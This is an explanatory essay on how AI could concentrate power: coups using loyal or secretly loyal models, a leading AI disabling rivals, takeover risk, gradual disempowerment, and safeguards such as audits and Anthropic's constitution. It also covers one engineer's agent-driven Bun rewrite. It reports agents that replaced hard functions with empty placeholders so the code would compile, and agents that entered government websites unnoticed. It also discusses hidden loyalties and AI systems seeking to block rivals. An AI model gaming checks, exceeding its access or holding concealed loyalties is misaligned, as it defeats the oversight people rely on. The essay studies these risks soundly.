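An AI leader might not wait for economic growth if it could disable its rivals first. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in *The Polarity Problem*. They assume that the first powerful AI wants to prevent any other from challenging it. The outcome depends on the time A that the leader needs to prepare an attack, the time D that the second AI needs to prepare a defence, and the lag L between them. The leader wins, and the world becomes unipolar, if

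A < L + D

Suppose the lag is 120 days, an attack takes 200 days to prepare and a defence takes 30. The second AI has its defence ready after 150 days, before the attack comes. If more capable AI makes both preparations ten times faster but the lag stays the same, the attack is ready after 20 days and the defence only after 123. Speeding up both sides equally has helped the leader, for the same reason that a four-month lead grew in the earlier calculation.

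Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, its probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. The model helps us see what matters, but we can't use it to predict the outcome until someone estimates those times.

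Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be quicker than defence, and use cybersecurity to explain why. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's flaw. If the defender can find and repair 99 of them, that chance falls to 1 per cent. More investment can therefore shift the advantage to defence. Anthropic's partners had an opportunity to find and repair flaws early when they received Mythos before the public, though Epoch's Firefox test shows that a repair can help attackers until users install it.

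The model defines an attack as something that permanently disempowers any rival that lacks a defence, which makes the leader's task look easier than it would be. A leader would also have to find a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons, some of which can be hidden on submarines. Doing so might take much longer than breaking into a data centre.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several powerful AIs than with one. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI would be safe one time in ten, whereas about a tenth of a large population of AIs would side with humanity and could form alliances. They accept that a long war among AIs could make the multipolar world worse. Cotra raises another doubt, which is that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the same fault could appear in all of them.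 American and Chinese military AIs might even cooperate against both governments.

### Depending on the leader for protection

Cotra's greatest concern about a fast-moving leader is that everyone else might need its help to defend themselves against it. Police need cars to catch criminals who drive, she writes, and people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Using AI for defence works while several companies sell models of similar strength. If Anthropic's best model, Claude, became far stronger than any other, people might have to rely on that same model for protection against it.

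The leading AI company might gain the means to take over a government. It could sell its AI to the army and the police, who would then depend on a system that might secretly obey the company. It could also keep its best model to itself and develop weapons that threatened the American military.

Keeping several developers level would reduce this danger, but Cotra thinks a close race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, and that nobody can control the race precisely enough to keep it level. She suggests that governments require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to put obeying the law before obeying the company. Outside inspectors would have to verify both.

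The first rule would make it harder for a company to turn a research lead into a private advantage. It would also conflict with the restrictions on models such as Mythos, because a company can't both offer its strongest model to every buyer and keep it away from criminals. Governments could make an exception for dangerous abilities, but those are the abilities that would give the company power over everyone else.

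All these scenarios also depend on what governments do. Davidson sets aside military intervention when he considers countries, and he admits that a company would have to resist its own government for months while it built industrial power. A government that saw a company approaching that power would have strong reasons to step in, and could do so while the company's data centres still depended on the public electricity grid. One of Cotra's readers thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. After nationalisation, the president and a few officials might control how the strongest AI behaves and who can use it.

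## Taking over a state with a very small group and AI

A president who controlled today's strongest AI would still need soldiers to follow orders, tax officials to collect money, and judges and civil servants to treat the president's decisions as valid. If AI could do all of this work, a few people could command a state by themselves. They would have more individual leverage than any ruler in history, while their fellow citizens might have almost none.

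### Why coups and dictatorships need helpers

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Within three hours, 190 members had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. The judges wrote that parliament had been able to act so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

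The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse or warn somebody. If each of n people has an independent chance q of doing so, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| People the plot needs | If each has a 1% chance of refusing | If each has a 5% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically zero |

Real plotters do better than this because they recruit people they trust, and because a coup can survive some refusals, since many soldiers wait to see which side is winning. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, about half of which succeeded.

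A plotter who takes over a state still depends on other people to run it. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, points out that a dictator needs censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom may steal, lie or conspire against him. The most capable are the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. So dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to talented ones, and their states have been badly run as a result.

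Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think dictators could use AI to escape this trap, either by monitoring subordinates more closely or by replacing them. An AI system could, for example, flag a change in a local official's spending. China tried closer monitoring with a system called Zero Trust, which cross-referenced official records to look for corruption. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that some local governments had stopped using it, apparently because it made officials uncomfortable. Replacing the officials with AI would avoid this problem.

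Dean Ball extends the argument to money in *These Parchment Barriers*. Governments have relied on taxing people's wages and output, so they have needed people to be willing to work and pay. A state that collected its revenue from data centres, and used machines for policing and paperwork, could function without that cooperation. Governments that needed mass armies sometimes gave their soldiers votes or taxed the rich on their behalf, but a ruler with an automated army would not have that reason to make concessions.

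### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyberattack. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to use such AI for a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

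A powerful head of state could push for military AI that is loyal to him personally and puts his orders above the law. Armies will probably be cautious about adopting fully autonomous weapons, but fear of a rival could make them hurry. Once machines had replaced the soldiers, nobody lower in the chain of command could refuse an unlawful order. Loyal AI in civilian offices could help him watch, censor and prosecute his opponents until few checks on his power remained, without sending in the army. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. He could later replace the people who had helped him, so he would not depend on them either.

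An AI system could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the public while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI projects, especially those who have already replaced their staff with AI that obeys them. Such a person could have one generation of AI build a secret loyalty into the next, and no other human would need to know. An army and several ministries might then install copies of the same compromised model, each believing it had bought an ordinary product.

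A few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to the strongest system and use it to plan, persuade and develop weapons. They might gain power gradually until they could attempt a coup. Judges, journalists and opposition politicians would have much weaker tools for working out what was happening.

Each risk factor makes the others worse. If only a few people can use a model, outsiders cannot test it for hidden loyalties. If those people also use AI for most of their work, few employees are left to raise the alarm.

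### A 23 per cent chance

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (26 November 2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The essay, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is a 40 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, for example, this danger adds about 9 percentage points to the overall risk, rather than 23.

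The 23 per cent is largely one person's judgement. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Small changes in the inputs of such a model can greatly change the result. If a takeover requires four steps, the plan has a 6 per cent chance of success when each step has a 50 per cent chance, and a 24 per cent chance when each has a 70 per cent chance. The essay's ranking of the routes is probably more useful than its overall estimate, because we can compare the obstacles without knowing the exact odds.

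Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. An autocrat has already dealt with most of his opponents at home, so his main obstacles are foreign. China is the most obvious candidate, but it has far less computing power than the United States, and its best models have trailed by several months. It would also have to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. These are serious obstacles in 2026, but the estimate covers the rest of the century.

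The other main route is an alliance between a democratic head of government, such as a president, and a leading AI company. It would combine the president's lawful command of the army with a frontier model, which the president could not build without the company. The government, which ought to stop a company from seizing power, would instead be helping it. Courts, legislators, military officers and voters at the next election could still stop them, but they act slowly and would have to notice the danger first.

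Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because, in nonplus's view, a company's own government can notice its growing power and intervene. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly described one such route to his staff, in which a developer with self-improving AI gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relies on a report by The Information, he called this outcome terrible and preferred international oversight. He also told staff that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to competitors.

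A government may take a long time to stop a company, even when it has the power to do so. In *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a column for Bloomberg, Mukunda compares the AI developers with the British East India Company. The Company ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It won the right to tax Bengal in 1765 and raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or received payments from it, which helps to explain why Parliament was slow to act against it. Britain took over the Company's army and territory only after the Indian uprising of 1857.

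That uprising began among the Company's own Indian soldiers. If its soldiers had been machines, the Company would not have faced a mutiny, and the British government might have waited even longer to act.

The estimate counts people, not states, so it could in principle include a world divided between several dictators. Such a world would be multipolar, but almost everyone in it would have very little individual leverage.

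### Losing power without a coup

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, also describes a future in which nobody seizes power by force. In this future, American elections continue, and the candidate who offers people the most attractive material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, chooses what to invest in and shapes what people read and believe.

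Hadshar doubts that today's checks and balances would prevent such a takeover. They evolved over centuries among people working at human speed, and a group with a vast AI workforce could move much faster. For example, a court that takes two years to rule against a company would do little to restrain it if the company could reorganise its whole business in a week.

Gradual concentration of power is also harder to recognise than a coup. A soldier ordered to fire on parliament knows that this is the moment to refuse, while a voter who is better off every year never faces such a moment, and each step may be legal. But gradual change gives people more chances to reverse course, and oligarchs who keep holding elections run some risk of losing one.

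This way out may not remain available. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a summary of Hadshar's longer profile of the problem, the process is likely to reinforce itself, since people who gain power through AI can use AI to protect it. Many officials, lawyers and academics work on concentrated power in general, but 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on the version driven by AI.

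In Hadshar's scenario, a few winners make the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a future in which possibly no human does. It argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well only because they depended on people to function. Once AI is better and cheaper, managers and officials who insist on keeping humans will lose to those who don't. Voters could try to protect human work by law, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of those profits on influencing lawmakers and public opinion.

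AI might also make voters harder to manage. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would help people who are being misled, but do less for people who understand the arrangement and are comfortable with it. Page's pessimistic scenario resembles Orwell's *1984*, in which the state watches people through the screens they watch. An AI agent could likewise record every question its user asks about the government.

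### Reasons to doubt a takeover

Would-be usurpers are unlikely to be the only people with powerful AI. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argues that several competing developers are much safer than one, and that open-weight models further reduce the risk of monopoly. He would like developers to use one another's AI to check their own. This is a good reason to worry less about a takeover by one company while its rivals are close behind, although Cotra warns that a small lead could become very large if AI speeds up AI research. It is less reassuring about a head of government, who might bring all the country's developers under his control. Citizens would have no army to resist him with, even if they had excellent open-weight models.

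Armed forces are slow to automate because they keep equipment for decades and drones need people to repair, fuel and load them. But a coup does not require a whole army. Plotters have often succeeded with a few units while the rest stayed in barracks, so a leader might need only a modest number of machines under his control if the human soldiers hesitated. If those soldiers fought him, he would probably lose. Slow automation therefore gives a lot of protection only when the remaining soldiers are willing to defend the constitution.

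Conspiracies also tend to leak, but if each of ten plotters has a 1 per cent chance of talking, the earlier arithmetic gives the plot a 90 per cent chance of staying secret. The risk of leaks provides most of its protection before AI replaces the engineers who train and test models, because until then a plot needs many more people. Outsiders cannot assume that a company's staff would notice something wrong. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator without the company noticing. Nobody had planned that intrusion, and a deliberate plot would be harder to find.

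Seizing power with AI could also be easier than governing well with it. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. But a dictator misled by his own data, like those Farrell and his co-authors describe, could still be hard to remove.

### When the AI has its own aims

Gunitsky retells a story by the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem about King Murdas, who fears betrayal and has his ministers and family killed. Murdas then uses machinery to extend himself throughout his capital, until he and his kingdom are one machine. When he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him. A dictator who replaced all his officials with AI would run a similar risk, because no loyal people would be left to help him if the AI stopped obeying.

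Some researchers think an AI takeover is a greater danger than a human coup. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in lectures that 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

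If AI systems end up in charge, it hardly matters whether one state or five were leading beforehand. *New 80k problem profile*, an online discussion of Hadshar's article, records two complaints about treating human and AI takeovers as separate problems. The first is that most real cases would involve both ambitious people and ambitious AI, so the two would be hard to tell apart at the time. The second is that humanity would lose most of what makes the future valuable whoever won.

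The distinction still matters for prevention. Teaching AI to do exactly what its controllers want would protect people against an AI takeover, but it would also let a would-be dictator use AI as the obedient officials he needs. That is why nonplus can assume that researchers have solved this problem and still arrive at 23 per cent. Rulers who had seized power might keep AI below its full potential to stay in charge of it, in which case their number would still matter.

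### Safeguards that bring back the power to refuse

James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, doubted that "parchment barriers" could restrain people who wanted more power, and Ball took his title from that remark. A written rule against AI-enabled coups needs someone who can refuse to break it. The main proposals give this role to the AI itself, rival institutions or outside inspectors.

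Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is an example of the first approach. It describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help with such an attempt, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable to courts or elections, and whether the people are acting openly.

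This would replace some of the human refusals that automation removes, but it is not equivalent to them, because soldiers each make their own decision and copies of Claude are likely to make much the same one. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove its reluctance. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised one, and a state planning to misuse AI might want a specialised model. Legitimacy can also be difficult to judge in a crisis, when a president may claim that he is the one defending the country's constitution.

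Anthropic decides what the document contains. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* notes that the company once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's principles but was free to ignore their input. Amodei has suggested that representative governments could eventually contribute, though he thinks legislatures are currently too slow.

A company can also refuse to let a government use its models for certain purposes. Mukunda describes Anthropic's conflict with the US Department of War after the company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Stead and Hobbs call this conflict a warning shot for future concentrations of power. One company's refusal achieves little if the government can buy a similar model from a competitor. Citizens would be better protected if the law set the same limits for every supplier.

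Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several institutions. If a legislature, the courts and the opposition had access to the same AI as the president, they could examine his plans and prepare a response just as quickly. He would then have to win their agreement or at least defeat them openly, rather than outthink them.

They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose a government buys one system from each of three suppliers, and each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If a coup needs all three systems to take part, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1 per cent. But if any one of them could carry out the coup alone, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 per cent. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if each system can block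 a coup by the others.

Outside audits would add people whom a plotter has to deceive or recruit. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look specifically for secret loyalties. But Görgen explains that the accord President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A board that the chief executive dominates would be a poor check on him if he were planning a coup.

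Amodei proposed stricter rules on 30 November 2026. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block both training and release. Covering internal use matters because a company planning to seize power would have no reason to release its best model. Hot Air, which is hostile to the plan, objects that many potential auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Whether or not that is true, an auditor who depends on the company adds little to the safeguard its own staff already provide by being able to refuse to help.

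A government that can block any model also gains power over every AI company, which is worrying if heads of government are the larger danger. Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and suggested joint oversight by several democracies. Joint oversight would take years to arrange. In the meantime, a national regulator would be harder for a president to misuse if the legislature appointed its leaders, its inspectors could report directly to the courts, and the president could not dismiss them alone.

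## One person with many AI agents

AI that lets a few people run a state without helpers could also let one person build something that used to take a team. The clearest examples so far come from software. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to move all of Bun from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun runs and packages programs written in JavaScript, the language behind most websites, and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month.

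### How Sumner did it

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Bun often crashed or leaked memory. It was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Rust's compiler rejects code with many of the mistakes they make in doing so. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig, with no time to fix bugs or add features, so the team would never have tried.

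He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and had Claude write up the conclusions as a guide. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated the code, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the new code, not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. This first translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of the translated code worked yet, so up to 64 agents at a time then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and every failing test.

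Sumner ran about 50 of these workflows and spent most of his time watching them and changing their instructions. At one point, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, since repaired, and the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the old one. These are Sumner's own figures, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. There is some independent evidence that the new version is in wide use, because Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer.

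If Sumner's estimate is right, he did about 690 days of skilled work in 11, or worked about 60 times faster. Few projects would allow this, because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million automatic checks and worked whatever language Bun was written in. Someone designing a new product has no such test for whether anybody will want it.

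Sumner was also unusually well placed. He had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, used computing that would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and could merge a million new lines into Bun, a popular program. He had written the first version of Bun by himself in a year, before such tools existed, so he was already exceptionally productive. His case shows that one well-placed engineer can now do a team's work, but it is much weaker evidence of what people who start with little can do.

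### The hope for small firms

Zuckerberg expects many more people to gain this kind of leverage. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, he called for "individual empowerment as the source of prosperity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’* reports his forecast that people will be able to start businesses without raising much capital, which will create jobs and a "more entrepreneurial" economy. In a longer essay for Meta, he gives examples such as one-person studios that design toys or furniture, and predicts that "each small business will be able to have a much larger impact".

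The Week's *Meta* quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who mocked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of a $1.5 trillion company, for posing as the "little guy". Zuckerberg's forecast could still be right.

Altman has said that he and other technology executives bet on when one person will first build a billion-dollar company. One of the best-documented cases so far is a much smaller company, Base44, which builds apps from written descriptions. Maor Shlomo started it without outside investors, and about six months later, in June 2025, the website company Wix bought it for roughly $80 million. TechCrunch reported that it had 250,000 users and made a $189,000 profit in May. It also had eight employees, so it was solo only in ownership. It depended on language models from larger developers, and Shlomo made most of his money from it by selling to a company with thousands of staff.

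Small teams could build very valuable companies before generative AI. Facebook, now Meta, bought the 13-person Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the 55-person WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. A small team's success can therefore still make a large company larger.

Figures on new businesses are inconclusive so far. Americans filed about 3.5 million business applications in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021, according to the US Census Bureau. AI cannot explain that increase because it came before ChatGPT was released. Only about a third of the 2021 applications looked likely to lead to a business with employees.

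Large firms also began using AI earlier than small ones. *AI Adoption in America* (2024), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, found that fewer than 6 per cent of American firms used AI in 2018, but most very large ones did. In the Census Bureau's 2025 surveys, firms with more than 250 employees were still more likely than average to use it. The gap ought to narrow, because the systems used in 2018 needed specialists, whereas anyone can now subscribe to a chatbot.

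### What most programmers gained

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to check. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, slightly more than double the 21.2 in early 2025.

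Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so he and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people use the tools more. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it was keen on AI and paid for plenty of it.

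The gains were similar for junior and senior engineers but larger for managers, many of whom had written little code before. Adoption raised output by about 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's software, but by only about 12 per cent in parts from before 2022, a gain that could have been due to chance.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much code to check. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Human reviewers also left written comments less often. Developers did not undo changes at a higher rate, but that measure misses problems that emerge slowly, such as code that nobody understands.

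*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI projects run by 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes by "fleet operators", who appear to direct many agents, the figure dropped below 30 per cent. This group's figure was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so AI explains only part of the difference.

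With fewer colleagues reading new code, someone could also more easily slip in the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

### From code to finished products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work unsupervised.

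| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for the people who test it and decide what to release. If both inputs count equally at one stage, that elasticity gives

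Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort and Y is finished output. All three start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. Sumner largely escaped this limit because Bun's automatic tests did most of the checking. As AI gets better at testing and design, other projects may escape it too.

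People can release more apps without gaining more influence. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but we cannot tell which from the data.

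Limited attention would produce this result even if all the new apps were good. Suppose 1,000 developers release one app each, and people spend 10,000 hours a month trying new apps. Each developer gets 10 hours of attention. If AI lets everyone release three apps, each app gets about 3.3 hours and each developer still gets 10. If only one developer has the AI, she gets almost 30. If everyone else has it, a developer without it gets about 3.3. Early access to a model can therefore be worth far more than access a few months later, and people may have to adopt AI just to keep the audience they have.

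Zuckerberg's own thought experiment has the same structure. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer today would gain from this, but it would only make her equal to her landlord. Meta plans to auction extra computing power, so the landlord might also be able to buy more of it for his AI lawyer.

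Much useful work doesn't compete for attention. A shopkeeper who writes a program for her own stockroom benefits even if nobody else sees it, and every user of Bun gains from fewer crashes. AI can improve many people's lives in this way without giving them more say over how society develops.

### Small teams and new directions

An older study suggests that small groups matter for a different reason. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each work replaced what came before it:

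D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

For a scientific paper, a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its sources. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its sources, D is 0.4. Swapping the first two numbers gives −0.4, the score of a paper that mostly develops existing ideas.

Smaller teams tended to score higher. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so the reason was not simply that unconventional people prefer small teams.

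Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in a 2025 paper that the measure D falls automatically as reference lists grow longer, and that the original findings on team size do not hold up well after accounting for this. The idea that small teams are more original is therefore less secure than it looked in 2019.

Even if small teams are more original, we don't know whether the same is true of one person directing 64 agents. That person keeps the advantage if it comes from needing few people to agree on a strange idea. But if small teams are original because they bring unusual knowledge, people who all consult the same model may become less original.

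### When one person can do too much harm

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) turns his worry about cheap means of destruction into a general argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

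Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone opposes, no authority can solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause great destruction. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

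If a means of mass destruction became cheap and easy, ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in a million would use it, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight, and they would have to stop about 99.999 per cent to make even one attack unlikely. Bostrom therefore considers constant surveillance of everyone, backed by effective global government, which would take away nearly all the power that the technology had given individuals.

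Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that such surveillance could make tyranny much worse. The argument is strongest for a weapon with no bottleneck and no defence. Most dangerous technologies so far have had a bottleneck, a defence or both. Governments could control the rare ingredients of nuclear weapons without watching every citizen, and AI developers are trying something similar when they restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities.

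Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on what individuals can use. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he says he is more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. He points out that malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, though he admits there are few precedents to judge by. That record is only moderately reassuring, because one reason for it may be that few people had the skill, which AI could supply.

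He proposes instead that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers who can use them to protect critical systems. This would leave the public's access mostly intact.

### A letter, a resignation and an essay

People can also change events by persuading others or by refusing to cooperate. On 28 July 2026, staff of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at the first count (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 within a day. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed in the same week that his employer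 argued for spreading powerful AI as widely as possible.

The letter addressed a problem that no signatory could solve alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a company that slows down by itself may lose its place to a rival. Staff at Google and OpenAI had made a related point in an earlier letter about military AI, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A public list of names lets each person see that others would act too.

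Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto credits the resignation with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream, though the attack on Hugging Face had already drawn attention to the subject.

Amodei's essay followed soon afterwards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI was now speeding up AI research, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

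1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and the White House accord had recommended similar measures for the whole industry.

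An outsider who published the same text would probably not have got this response. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because models were much weaker then and nothing like the Hugging Face attack had happened. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time. But in 2026 he could also give evaluators access to Anthropic, which none of the letter's signatories could do.

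Employees without Amodei's position have influence because they know what happens inside the companies and are hard to replace. In a 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies argued that people like them were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", according to The Hill. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, and the group complained that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking out.

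Refusing to work can have more effect than writing a letter. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff were overruling the board that was supposed to supervise the chief executive, so the same power can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it.

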